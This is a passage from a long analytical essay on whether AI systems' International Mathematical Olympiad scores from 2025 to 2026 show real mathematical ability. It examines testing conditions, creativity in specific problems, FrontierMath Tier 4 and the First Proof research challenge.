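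An early announcement may be discourteous to the students, but it does not make a proof worse. It matters for comparability only because OpenAI also did not take part in the arrangement for outsiders to mark its answers. Mowshowitz, who dismissed most of Tao's worries, considered this a real failure.

### One public model, two very different scores

The strongest evidence for Tao's general point came from models that anyone could use. MathArena tested five of them on the 2025 problems, using its own human-graded procedure, and none reached bronze. It made its code and the models' answers public. Marcus and Davis report that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13 points out of 42 and that none of the other four (o3, o4-mini, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1) averaged more than 7.

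Riehl concluded from the same test that no model had produced a complete solution, but Epoch AI credited Gemini 2.5 Pro with solving problem 3 when given four attempts. The two may have counted differently, an example of how much the results depend on how they are reported.

Within days of the announcements, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that they had used the same Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer five of the six problems correctly. They put the model through several steps with carefully written prompts, and gave it hints on two problems. They told it to solve problem 1 by induction, which means proving a statement for the smallest case and then showing that each case implies the next. For problem 2, a geometry problem, they told it to use coordinates.

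These are mild hints. Every olympiad student knows both methods, and a program could try a dozen such suggestions on every problem without knowing which would work. But a student who received the right one from her team leader would be cheating, and Tao's fifth change describes this case almost exactly. In a reply that appears to be theirs, the researchers also conceded that someone without mathematical training would find it "non-trivial" to get the same score, and said that they had spent time checking the solutions.

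In a later version of their work, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang describe an automatic procedure that checks and revises a model's proofs. They claim gold with any of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5, and their abstract mentions prompts but no hints. In MathArena's own tests, however, every model, including GPT-5, scored below 40 per cent on the same exam.

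So the same model could miss bronze or reach gold, depending on the procedure used to run it. This supports Tao's objection, but it also weakens the suspicion that the companies must have relied on hidden human help. If two researchers could get five solutions out of a public model, laboratories with better models and far more computing had less need for such help.

### Shanghai and the cost of a perfect score

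The 2026 contest met some of Tao's demands. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports a time limit and, according to Xiaohongshu, a ban on human intervention. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) adds that every company followed the same procedure.

The IMO has not published these rules, but both Xiaohongshu and the Nemotron team report official grading. A company would be unlikely to invent the Nemotron team's score of 30 points.

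A ban on intervention stops a leader from stepping in when a student is stuck, but it does not rule out hints written into the instructions beforehand. The published accounts do not give the time limit, the computing allowed or the number of parallel attempts. They also do not list the entrants, so a company could still have withdrawn quietly. According to Chen, Xiaohongshu has promised to release dots-note-3.0 as open source "in the near future", which would at least let outsiders test whether the model can repeat its score.

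Another olympiad has shown that stricter arrangements are possible. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students, ran a separate track for AI models in 2026. Its rules required organisations to register between 1 June and 15 July, before the contest (IOAI, 2026). Registration makes it harder to withdraw unnoticed. Each organisation could propose one jury member, but the olympiad's own committees made the binding decisions.

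*IMO 2025*, written by a grader, had asked for something similar, with public conditions set by an arbiter outside the AI companies. The IMO could fill that role, though it is no longer entirely separate from those companies. Its *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners* (2026) calls OpenAI a "Diamond sponsor" of the IMO Association. There is no sign that the sponsorship has affected marking, but it is one more reason to publish the rules.

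More is known about the cost of public models than about the cost of the official entries. In Cline's test on the 2026 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 points for $3.23 and Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for $17.20. Cline published the models' working and the prices. Two AI judges graded the proofs without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

The test has a worse form of the weakness Riehl described, because Cline counted only the best scores, so the judges rather than the model chose which attempts counted. The prices also appear to cover only the best runs, though several failed runs at three dollars each would not add much. If the AI judges were right, a run with a perfect score cost about three dollars in 2026, whereas in 2025 a sceptic could still suppose that gold had taken an enormous amount of computing.

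A reader of Marcus and Davis's article had asked for the same result from a self-contained system running on 100 watts, which would use 0.9 kilowatt-hours over the nine hours of the contest. DeepSeek V4 Flash's run cost 12 cents, enough for 1.2 kilowatt-hours if it all went on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The reader's condition has not been met, because the model does not run on a 100-watt machine and its score depends on Cline's generous counting. But the energy gap between student and machine may already be small.

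### Unfair to the students, or no sign of ability

The objection combines two claims. The first is that the comparison is unfair to the students, so a system that scores 35 points has not matched a student who scores 35. The second is that the score does not show that the system can solve olympiad problems.

The fairness claim refines a concern that people had long before the gold. The Grand Challenge had rules about conditions in 2019, and Kevin Buzzard joked about AlphaProof's slowness in 2024. Tao's reason for the claim applies to people as well as machines, since the same changes in conditions would distort a contest between students. He said a controlled test would satisfy him if the competitors had not chosen its methods, and he declined to comment on any self-reported result, good or bad, whose methods had not been disclosed in advance.

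Generous conditions make a success less impressive, but they would also have made a failure more telling. Anyone who thinks the machines had an unfair advantage should therefore have been more struck by a loss. It is still unknown whether Tao would honour his condition, because Shanghai met only part of it.

A commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* accused Tao of moving from appreciating AI to a second stage of denial, in which "you can't compare AI to humans". Tao had said only that such comparisons need a controlled method, and he said the same of comparisons between AI models. Marcus and Davis thought he was snubbing OpenAI, but he added a note to the thread saying he had no single result in mind.

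Mowshowitz gave the best reply. He accepted Tao's points as valid but compared raising them to criticising a talking horse's grammar. He argued that AI systems can run many attempts at once in ordinary use, so there is no reason to forbid it when testing what they can do. He also claimed that 99.99 per cent of high school students would still almost always score zero with nearly all of Tao's changes in their favour. This is plausible, and it does not contradict Tao, who was talking about members of olympiad teams. Such help can turn a bronze medallist into a gold medallist, but not an average pupil. Even if their results are heavily discounted for this help, the systems of 2025 belonged among strong olympiad students.

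The objection is much weaker as a claim about ability. A system given more time, more computing and parallel attempts uses more resources, but it still finds the solution. The Grand Challenge had allowed unlimited computing, and Christiano's terms had allowed automatic selection and marking by the company itself. Anyone who rejected the 2025 scores on those grounds needed a reason that had not been available earlier. There would be better grounds for rejecting them if people had given the system hints or picked its answers, because people would then have done some of the work.

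It is also harder here to judge failures and successes by the same standard. MathArena's low scores came from particular conditions, just as the companies' high scores did. A sceptic who cited the low scores as proof that models could not solve olympiad problems could not dismiss the high ones merely because conditions matter.

Marcus and Davis did better, because they called the results impressive and listed what they still wanted to know, including the cost of each problem and how the systems were trained. They wrote that nobody would really know what the results meant until outside scientists could examine the systems. Most of those questions remain open for the two July 2025 systems. But the evidence that AI can solve Olympiad problems no longer depends on the companies' word. Riehl had said she would trust an AI's proof only if a proof assistant could check it, and in 2026 an open-source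 agent proved all six of that year's problems in the proof assistant Lean.

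## The objection that competition problems are a closed genre needing no creativity

Somebody can accept that AI systems solve olympiad problems and still deny that they need any insight to do it. The reasoning has five steps:

1. The syllabus is fixed. All the problems come from four areas of school mathematics.
2. Every problem has a solution that a student can find and write down within a few hours.
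3. AI systems have trained on decades of past problems and on the techniques that coaches teach.
4. A system can therefore solve new problems by recombining these techniques, or by grinding through more cases and algebra than any student would put up with.
5. So a high score shows no insight or creativity.

Hardly anyone disputes the first three steps, which describe a closed genre. The fourth is a claim about how systems find their solutions, and it could be true of only some problems. The fifth assumes that recombining known techniques is never creative, which is not at all obvious.

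Kevin Buzzard raised the objection before the gold, calling olympiad problems "born solved" in May 2025. After the result, a commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* argued that success at the contest does not require general intelligence, since specialised systems such as AlphaProof had already done well at it, and that training tends to find shortcuts. Others assumed the opposite, including Scientific American, which wrote that each problem in the 2025 contest "demands sustained reasoning and creativity".

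Training data helps, but it's easy to overrate how much. *MathArena* (2025) reports tests of more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, all too new for the models to have seen the answers, though they could still have remembered a technique or a related theorem. Remembering a theorem may not be enough. In a preview of the 2025 contest written for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham noted that one problem at that year's USAMO was related to a fairly obscure topic called Gabriel graphs. The models' answers showed that they had recognised the connection, which the organisers probably did not expect of any student, but the models still could not solve the problem.

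### What Burnham meant by creativity

Burnham's preview is the best test of the objection, because he said in advance what would count against it. He called medals a "fickle metric", since the cutoff depends only on how people score, and people and machines find different problems hard. He thought the most interesting result would be evidence of creative problem-solving, whatever the colour of the medal. He wrote that finding such evidence would require looking at the particular problems and how the systems solved them.

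He thought the harder olympiad problems require abstraction, creativity and depth as well as background knowledge and careful proof-writing. Abstraction means deriving general truths about the subject instead of manipulating formulas. Creativity means coming up with something new, not just applying what one knows, and depth is the number of steps in the solution.

One of his examples of creativity is problem 5 of 2024. A snail has to cross a board of 2024 rows and 2023 columns, from the first row to the last. Every row except those two contains one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. When the snail meets a monster, it must start again from the first row, but it remembers where the monster was. How many attempts does it need to be certain of getting across?

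The answer is three. On the first attempt the snail walks along the second row until it meets that row's monster. Suppose this happens somewhere in the middle of the row. That column can hold no other monster, so it is safe from the third row down. To get into it, the snail goes round the monster on one side and enters through the third row. If it meets a monster there, it goes round the other side, because the third row has only one. (If the first monster is at the edge of the board, the snail has to come down in a staircase pattern, which takes a little more care.)

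The problem's solution contains no calculation and uses no theorem, so there is very little to look up or compute. AlphaProof failed to solve the problem in 2024. Burnham gave it to OpenAI's o4-mini-high 100 times in 2025, and the model never solved it.

### Grinding through problem 6 of 2024

AlphaProof did solve problem 6 of that year, which very few students managed. The problem is about functions f that take rational numbers to rational numbers and satisfy at least one of two equations for every pair x and y:

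f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

Contestants had to find, with proof, the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for a single such function. The answer is two.

People usually start by proving general facts about f. If x and y are equal, both equations become f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x). Now suppose that f(a) = f(b), and put x = a and y = b. The first equation becomes a + f(a) = f(a) + b, and the second becomes b + f(b) = a + f(b). Either way a = b, so f never takes the same value twice. Burnham says that the later steps are harder but similar in kind.

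AlphaProof applied the original property repeatedly until it had what Burnham loosely described as a long and tedious case-by-case analysis. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for graders resembles it. Burnham suspected that most mathematicians would consider this approach a dead end for most interesting problems.

This is the best evidence for the fourth step of the objection, but even here grinding alone was not quite enough. A complete solution also needs an example of a function for which f(r) + f(−r) takes two values. One is f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. It gives 0 when r is a whole number and −2 otherwise. AlphaProof earned full marks, so it must have found an example, and analysing why there cannot be three values doesn't produce one. Burnham, who was unimpressed by a proof, therefore does not necessarily disagree with Timothy Gowers,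 who marked AlphaProof's work and was impressed by a construction.

The problem also shows why difficulty is a poor guide to creativity. Evan Chen's *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) rates problem 6 at 40 and the snail problem at 35, yet the machine solved the higher-rated one. The scale counts tedium as well as ideas, and tedium is a far greater obstacle for a student than for a machine. Chen gives 15 to a 2012 problem that has no real trick, because its cases are easy to get wrong and take a long time.

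### What the 2025 problems asked for

Before the 2025 contest, Burnham put the chance that AlphaProof would impress him with its creativity at 5 per cent. He thought it 60 per cent likely that at least one general language model would solve three problems, but only 5 per cent likely that one would produce a "qualitatively creative solution" or solve problem 3 or problem 6.

Two language models then solved problem 3. It concerns functions f from the positive whole numbers to themselves such that f(a) always divides b^a − f(b)^f(a), whatever a and b are. The question is how large f(n) can be compared with n, and the answer is four times as large. Most of the proof consists of putting in well-chosen numbers:

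- Put a = b = n. Then f(n) divides n^n − f(n)^f(n), so it divides n^n.
- Put in prime numbers. With a little more work this shows that, unless f(n) = n for every n, f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.
- Suppose an odd prime r divides f(n), and put a = n and b = r. Then r divides r^n − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) is a power of 2.
- Put a = n and b = 3. Then f(n) divides 3^n − 1. If n is even, the largest power of 2 that divides 3^n − 1 is four times the largest that divides n, so f(n) is at most 4n. If n is odd, f(n) = 1.

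An example reaches the limit. Let f(n) be 1 for odd n, 16 for n = 4, and 2 for every other even n.

Chen rated this problem's difficulty at only 25. In his August article for Epoch AI, Burnham wrote that it can be solved by doing the obvious things, and that both companies' proofs took the same approach people do, with small variations. So the models did not grind out a solution here, but they did not need a surprising idea either.

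Problem 1, the easiest for people, was more revealing. It concerns a triangle of points (a, b), where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1. A set of n different lines must cover every point. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, and contestants must find how many of the n lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3, however large n is.

The sketch in *IMO 2025* starts from the fact that the number of points grows like n² while there are only n lines, so the lines must cover the points efficiently. The sides of the triangle, including its corners, contain 3n − 3 points, and a line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them. If no line ran along a side, the n lines would cover at most 2n of these points, which is too few when n is more than 3. So at least one line runs along a side. Removing that line and its points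 leaves the same puzzle with n − 1 lines and the same number of sunny ones. Repeating this leads down to n = 3, where there are six points and three lines to check.

A person can see that removing one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle. The models apparently could not, and wrote paragraphs of algebra for a step that takes one sentence in Chen's solution. If the line a = 1 is removed, for example, one can replace a by a − 1 throughout and confirm that the remaining points satisfy a + b ≤ n. Burnham attributed the models' reliance on algebra to a lack of spatial intuition, which he had noticed in language models before. None of the public models that MathArena tested solved the problem.

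This is different from what AlphaProof did, although a critic might still count it as grinding. The models reduced the puzzle from n lines to n − 1, as a person would, and used algebra only in place of the picture. Problem 2, a geometry problem, is a better example of grinding, although Burnham thought it was a grind for people too. He called problems 4 and 5 straightforward.

He concluded that the five solved problems had required nothing that existing models had not already shown. He did consider the models' reliability a real accomplishment, since each could submit only one answer per problem and left no logical gaps in any of the five.

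### Whether Burnham moved the goalposts

A language model solved problem 3, which was exactly the event to which Burnham had given a 5 per cent chance, and he then said that little had been learned. He seems to have changed his standard after the result, so his case is worth testing against the five questions.

He does well on the first four. His warning about medals and his interest in creativity were on record before the contest. He had also written that he would not make much of it if the systems did no better than before, because the problems might have been unusually hard for them. He discounted problem 3 because of its low rating, which came from Chen and not from him. And he had named results that would satisfy him, such as a language model solving a problem as creative as the snail one. A solution to problem 3 or 6 with substantial creativity and abstraction would have been "wow"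 territory.

His record is weaker on the last question, whether he kept his word. He had also written that a solution to problem 3 or 6 would "at a minimum" be a leap forward in writing proofs, if only because such proofs are long. In August he called the result incremental. He could not have known in July that problem 3 would be so easy, which excuses much of the change. But his August article should have mentioned the 5 per cent forecast.

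Burnham's forecast of 5 per cent was probably too low. In Chen's ratings for 2000 to 2024, at least one of problems 3 and 6 was rated 25 or lower in three of the 25 years, and 30 or lower in six. A USAMO problem that Google's Deep Think had already solved in May was rated 30, and Burnham himself thought some problems of about this level were within the model's reach. So there was a 12 to 24 per cent chance that the contest would include a problem 3 or 6 that was no harder than those. Even allowing for the model failing on some of them, a 5 per cent forecast made little allowance for an easy year. But his mistake was about the probability of an event that was a poor measure of creativity, so it doesn't undermine his account of creativity.

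### Tiling the grid

Problem 6 of 2025, the tiling problem, did require what Burnham was looking for. Contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that could cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column.

The obvious arrangement puts the holes along a diagonal and fills each row with one strip on either side of its hole. The first and last rows need only one strip, so the total is 2n − 2, or 4,048 for the contest's grid. This answer is tempting because no tiling with the holes on the diagonal uses fewer pieces.

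But the holes don't have to go on the diagonal. On a grid with four rows, putting them there takes six tiles, while the arrangement below takes five. Dots are holes, and squares with the same letter belong to the same tile.

```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

This pinwheel extends to any grid whose side is a square number, n = k². In row r, put the hole in the column whose number is the remainder when kr is divided by k² + 1. Since k and k² + 1 have no common factor, no two holes share a column. Between the holes there is room for (k − 1)² square tiles with sides of length k, and 4(k − 1) smaller tiles fill the gaps along the edges. The total is

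(k − 1)² + 4(k − 1) = k² + 2k − 3 = n + 2k − 3.

| Side of the grid, n | k | Holes on the diagonal, 2n − 2 | Pinwheel, n + 2k − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 | 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 2025 | 45 | 4,048 | 2,112 |

On the contest's grid, the pinwheel arrangement uses 1,936 large squares and 176 smaller tiles. In total, that is little more than half as many tiles as the diagonal arrangement uses.

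Proving that 2,112 is the minimum is much harder than finding it. *Notes on IMO 2025* (2026) describes finding the best arrangement unaided, but struggling to prove it was the best and needing help from a post on an online forum. The proof is hard because it has to cover every possible placement of the holes. The number of placements has more than 5,800 digits, and a different placement may need a completely different tiling.

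The solution uses a quantity that does not appear in the problem statement. Reading the holes from left to right, let a be the length of the longest sequence in which each hole is higher than the one before, and let b be the length of the longest in which each is lower. For holes on a diagonal, one of these numbers is n and the other is 1.

Now draw a path through each of the two sequences, from corner to corner of the grid. The paths cross and divide the grid into top, bottom, left and right regions. For each hole in the top region, mark the square just above it. For each hole in the bottom, left or right region, mark the square just below it, to its left or to its right, respectively. A hole on one of the paths gets a mark for both regions it touches, and a hole where the paths cross gets all four.

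No tile can cover two marked squares, because it would also have to cover a hole, so there must be at least as many tiles as marked squares. Four of the marks fall outside the grid. If the paths cross at a hole, n + a + b − 3 marks remain inside it.

In 1935 Paul Erdős and George Szekeres proved that a times b is always at least n. When n = k², this means that a + b is at least 2k, so there are at least n + 2k − 3 tiles, exactly as many as in the pinwheel. (If the paths do not cross at a hole, there is one mark fewer, but the bound still holds. If a + b equals 2k, then a and b both equal k and every hole lies on a longest sequence of each kind, so one can choose two sequences that share a hole. Otherwise a + b is at least 2k + 1, which makes up for the missing mark.) The diagonal is a bad choice because its holes are too orderly. A better arrangement mixes them up, but the theorem limits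 how mixed up they can be.

Each part of this proof is elementary, and the theorem is well known among olympiad contestants. It surely appears many times in the training data of language models. Yet neither of the gold-scoring models even found the number 2,112. The theorem did not help them, because nothing in a question about tiles suggests rising and falling sequences. The problem fits the first three steps of the objection but refutes the fourth, at least for the systems of July 2025, because recombining and grinding were not enough to solve it.

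A critic who says olympiad problems need no creativity therefore cannot also cite this failure as evidence that machines lack it. If the failure does show a lack of creativity, then some olympiad problems need it, and a machine that solves such a problem deserves credit for being creative.

### The 2026 problems

Models kept improving on harder contest problems after July 2025. Epoch AI later compared models' accuracy with problem difficulty, using a scale that merges Chen's ratings with those of Art of Problem Solving, the forum and teaching company. Public models solved more than 95 per cent of problems rated up to 5. At ratings of 6 and 7, GPT-5 solved more than 67 per cent, and Epoch AI attributed the shortfall to unreliability.

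If the perfect scores claimed in July 2026 are accurate, AI systems solved every problem on the exam, so it matters whether any problem needed creativity. *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026) does not rate the problems, but its solutions show what each one requires. The last column of the table applies Burnham's definition of creativity, which takes judgement.

| Problem | Subject | Main idea in Chen's solution | Creativity needed |
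|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Numbers on a blackboard | Find a quantity that no move changes | Little |
| 2 | Geometry | Turn the angles into circles, then add two midpoints | Some |
| 3 | Dividing a stick | Compare all collections of pieces at once | Much |
| 4 | Cutting a triangle | Follow the angles that are not multiples of the target | Some |
| 5 | Functions | Apply the function repeatedly, or calculate | Little |
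| 6 | A sequence of whole numbers | Show that only finitely many primes matter | Much |

Problem 3 has the strongest claim to needing creativity. Two players, Liu Bang and Xiang Yu, share a stick of length 1. Liu marks up to n points on it, then Xiang marks up to n more, and they cut the stick at all the marks. They then take turns choosing a piece, with Liu going first. The task is to find how much of the stick Liu can be sure of getting.

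If n is 1, Liu should put his mark a third of the way along. Xiang's best reply is to halve the longer part. That leaves three equal pieces, and Liu takes two of them. In general, Liu should divide the stick in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2^n, which guarantees him 2^n / (2^(n+1) − 1) of the stick.

Somebody who guesses this still has to show that Xiang can always limit Liu to that share. A natural plan is for Xiang to cut one of the two longest pieces at each step to make an equal pair. Chen reports that this was a common approach and gives five lengths, 12.80, 6.42, 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09, for which every version of it fails.

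The successful approach considers all the pieces at once instead of working in steps. Liu's marks leave up to n + 1 pieces, which can form 2^(n+1) different collections, counting the empty one. Their total lengths all lie between 0 and 1, so two of the collections must have totals that differ by at most 1/(2^(n+1) − 1). Xiang removes any shared pieces from both, lays out what remains of each collection in a row, and cuts the two rows so that almost everything falls into equal pairs. He halves the pieces that are in neither row. When the players choose, equal pieces cancel out, so Liu's lead is no more than the small difference between the rows.

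The last part is a pigeonhole argument, a technique every contestant knows. As with the tiling problem, seeing that it applies is the new part. It would also be hard to find the answer by brute force, because Liu can divide the stick in infinitely many ways.

Problem 6 is similar. It starts a sequence with a whole number greater than 1, and each new term is the next number that shares a factor greater than 1 with every earlier term. Starting from 15, the sequence runs 15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42 and so on. These are the numbers from 15 upwards that are divisible by at least two of 2, 3 and 5, so the pattern repeats every 30. Contestants had to prove that a pattern of this kind always appears. Even some experts went wrong on it. Chen says that several coordinators tried to prove a more general version, which ignores the order of the whole numbers, and that version is false.

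The evidence that machines solved these two problems is good but not perfect. The Nemotron system received only one point for each, and the IMO has not yet confirmed the perfect scores that The Straits Times reported. AI judges gave GPT-5.6 Sol full marks in Cline's test, in which each model received only the problem and an instruction to submit its strongest complete solution.

The open-source agent's Lean proofs of all six problems are more convincing, because their correctness does not depend on anybody's marking. The agent worked after the contest, when people had already posted solutions online. But one of the models it used, Kimi K3, was in use within about a week of the exam, almost certainly too early for its training data to include those solutions.

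By late 2026, machines had very probably solved at least two problems that required creativity in Burnham's sense. This refutes the claim that they can win gold only because the problems they solve never require it. They may have solved them as Chen did or by a longer route, since a proof that passes in Lean can still be as ugly as AlphaProof's was in 2024. Cline has published its models' working, so anyone who knows the genre could now do for these problems what Burnham did for those of 2025.

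### Contestants train for the genre too

The objection also applies to people. Chen's guide to his scale quotes the coach Arthur Engel, who wrote that a problem changes "from impossible to trivial" if the student solved a related one in training. Chen's ratings assume well-trained students who know the standard techniques he lists but haven't come across any obscure result that makes the problem easy.

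*What It's Like To Solve a Math Olympiad Problem* shows how someone with this training thinks. Its author, who was on the United States team in 1983 and 1984, recorded his thoughts while solving problem 3 of 2024, which AlphaProof had failed to solve. The problem starts with any list of positive whole numbers, and each new entry is the number of times the previous entry has appeared so far. A list that starts with a single 1 continues 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, and every second number is 1. Contestants had to prove that, whatever the starting list, either the entries in odd positions or those in even positions eventually repeat.

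He began by working out examples, as his coaches had taught him. He guessed that 1 would always be the most common number, then found a counterexample. He tried the standard method of looking for a measure of disorder that could only decrease, but could not find one. Then he remembered another method, which uses the fact that a process must eventually repeat itself if each stage depends only on the one before and there are finitely many possible stages. It didn't fit, because each number in the list depends on all the earlier ones. He made it fit by tracking only the differences between the counts of the small numbers, and by proving that these differences could never grow beyond a certain size.

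He thinks there is "nothing mysterious" about the skills involved, and nearly everything he used came from a stock of methods he had learned. If that means he solved the problem without creativity, then human gold medallists also solve problems without it, and the objection doesn't distinguish them from machines. If adapting a familiar method to fit a problem counts as creative, it should also count when a machine does it.

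A better distinction between students and language models is that students see far fewer problems and lack a model's opportunities for search. Google also gave its model additional training on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, according to the announcement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. In people, success at the contest goes along with ability outside it. Burnham notes that at least a third of Fields medallists had won IMO medals when they were young. The same score could mean less in a machine if its skill did not extend beyond the school syllabus. A critic can hold this view without a double standard, and would then predict that systems with gold-medal scores will do badly on mathematics that nobody sets for schoolchildren.

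### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. The problems in its top tier, Tier 4, are at research level, and most of the mathematics they require is far outside the olympiad syllabus. But their authors know the answers, which makes Tier 4 a good test of whether a machine's ability depends on that syllabus.

The critic's prediction was correct when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the month of the olympiad golds. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, from the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026), reports that the best system scored about 5 per cent on the original 50 problems. Anyone who inferred from the golds that AI had mastered mathematics in general was badly wrong at that point.

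It did not stay correct for long. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and it later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it could no longer be used to tell the best systems apart.

The two percentages come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems and was part of a revision that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors cannot explain the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect solver would have scored 58 per cent in 2025, when the best system scored about 5 per cent.

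Tier 4 is weaker than the olympiad in one respect, because it checks only final answers, not proofs. Luck cannot plausibly explain correct answers to nearly all of 43 research-level problems, but some of those answers may rest on arguments that an olympiad grader would reject.

The result also does not show that training on olympiad problems made the difference. GPT-6 Astra came more than a year after the systems of July 2025, and its developers had every reason to train it on advanced mathematics too. But the result does show that AI systems can now solve problems beyond the school syllabus. The first step of the objection is no longer persuasive, and neither is the part of the third step that relies on past olympiad papers. The second step still applies in a weaker form. A Tier 4 problem may not have a short solution, but whoever set it already knew the answer, whereas nobody yet knows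 the answers to the questions mathematicians work on.

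## The objection that timed puzzles differ from research

After AI systems achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025, several mathematicians said an olympiad score was a poor guide to ability in research, which can take years and may never succeed.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, stated this objection most carefully. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted on 21 July, he called a gold "obviously immensely impressive", but said an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. IMO contestants spend an average of 1.5 hours on each problem, while good research takes months or years. His list of likely obstacles included long context (keeping track of a lot of material at once), long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He added that some or all of these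 might be overcome soon, or might have been already.

Kevin Buzzard recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with his gold medal, he was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there. Emily Riehl quoted this remark in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* and contrasted the nine hours of an olympiad exam with the nine years that a research problem can take. When she asked chatbots about mathematics herself, they tended to be right about standard topics and subtly wrong at the cutting edge. For example, every model she asked treated idempotents (operations that change nothing further when repeated) as if they behaved the same way in weak infinite-dimensional categories as in ordinary ones, which experts in her field know is false.

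Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote that the IMO tests skills that are sometimes useful in original mathematics but far from the most important. Before the contest, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had predicted AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Marcus and Davis called this "pure fantasy", because AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture in 1996. They also criticised Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had written that the gold might end up looking like "a moon-landing moment for AI".

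The objection predates the gold result. Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 that a gold would reveal little about the deep facts of intelligence. David Silver of Google DeepMind said in July 2024 that good mathematicians also pose questions and invent new fields, and Buzzard complained in April 2025 that olympiad problems were not real mathematics. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem. So research is the older test of machine mathematics, though a contest is much easier to set and mark.

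Buzzard's anecdote supports the objection less than it seems to, because although he could not help anyone on arrival, he later became a research mathematician. His career suggests a delay of some years between winning gold and doing research, and in 2025 nobody knew how long it would be for a machine.

### What an exam leaves out

The objection combines four differences:

- **Length.** A contestant has an average of 90 minutes for each problem, while a research project can take years.
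- **Choice of question.** The Jury picks the olympiad problems, but researchers have to decide what is worth asking.
- **Guarantee of a solution.** Every olympiad problem has a solution that a student can write down. A research problem may have none within anyone's reach, and the statement to be proved may be false.
- **Grading.** Coordinators mark an olympiad script within days. Researchers have to judge whether their own proofs are right, and then persuade other people.

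A machine could overcome some of these differences and not others, so critics should say which ones they mean. Litt's list mostly concerns length and grading, because long context, planning and consistency matter more as a task gets longer, and rewards are unclear when nobody can tell whether an attempt has succeeded. Silver was instead talking about the choice of question.

### From 100 minutes to a month

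Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's gold, based an argument for optimism on how long problems take to solve. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), he described how his field had moved from school exercises that take a good mathematician a second or two, to a contest that allows about ten minutes a problem, and then to the IMO, which allows 90. If this continues, research problems are a later stage of the same progression.

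Suppose a system could manage tasks of 100 minutes in July 2025, and this length doubles every four months. A month of full-time work is about 10,000 minutes, so reaching it takes

log₂(10,000 / 100) ≈ 6.6 doublings,

or about 27 months. The table extends the calculation, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Human work | Minutes | Doublings from 100 minutes | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
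| One month | 10,000 | 6.6 | October 2027 |
| One year | 120,000 | 10.2 | December 2028 |
| Nine years (Riehl's example) | 1,080,000 | 13.4 | January 2030 |

These dates depend heavily on the assumed rate. By Wei's account, the growth from two seconds to 90 minutes had taken between eighteen months and two years, which is 11.4 doublings, or one every seven to nine weeks. At that pace, systems would have reached a month of work between June and September 2026. The faster extrapolation better predicted when AI would produce notable research, but this doesn't make the method sound.

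Time is a poor measure of difficulty, especially for a machine. A mathematician may spend much of nine years learning what other people have done, most of which a language model has already read. Tasks that are given the same time can also differ greatly in difficulty. Students had as long for the snail problem of 2024 as for the others, but o4-mini-high failed at it 100 times. An expert could answer Riehl's question about idempotents at once, but every model she tried got it wrong. Nobody knows how much work an open problem needs until somebody has solved it. Litt's comparison of hours with years described a real difference, but it could not show how far machines were from doing research.

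### First Proof

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians tried, through a project called First Proof, to assess objectively and realistically whether AI systems could solve research-level questions on their own. Kolda, in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, introduced the project as mathematicians "finally calling the industry's bluff" after years of publicity for olympiad scores.

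The team chose ten lemmas (smaller results used as steps towards a theorem) from its members' unreleased papers. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, AI companies and anyone else interested had one week to prove them. The mathematics went well beyond the school syllabus, and the team's proofs could not have been in any model's training data.

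OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed that six of his company's ten answers had a high chance of being correct. Scientific American reported that mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. On a later count, five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be right. Google DeepMind's agent, Aletheia, seemed to have six right, though experts disagreed about one. Each system solved several problems that the other could not. Litt put their combined total at perhaps eight and found the performance better than he had expected.

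Despite the successes, most of the submissions across all entrants looked like convincing nonsense, and Litt complained of thousands of pages of garbage. It was unclear how much help people had given the systems. Specialists had to read the proofs to find the good ones, which would be a lot of work even if half were correct, so the systems had not overcome the difference in grading.

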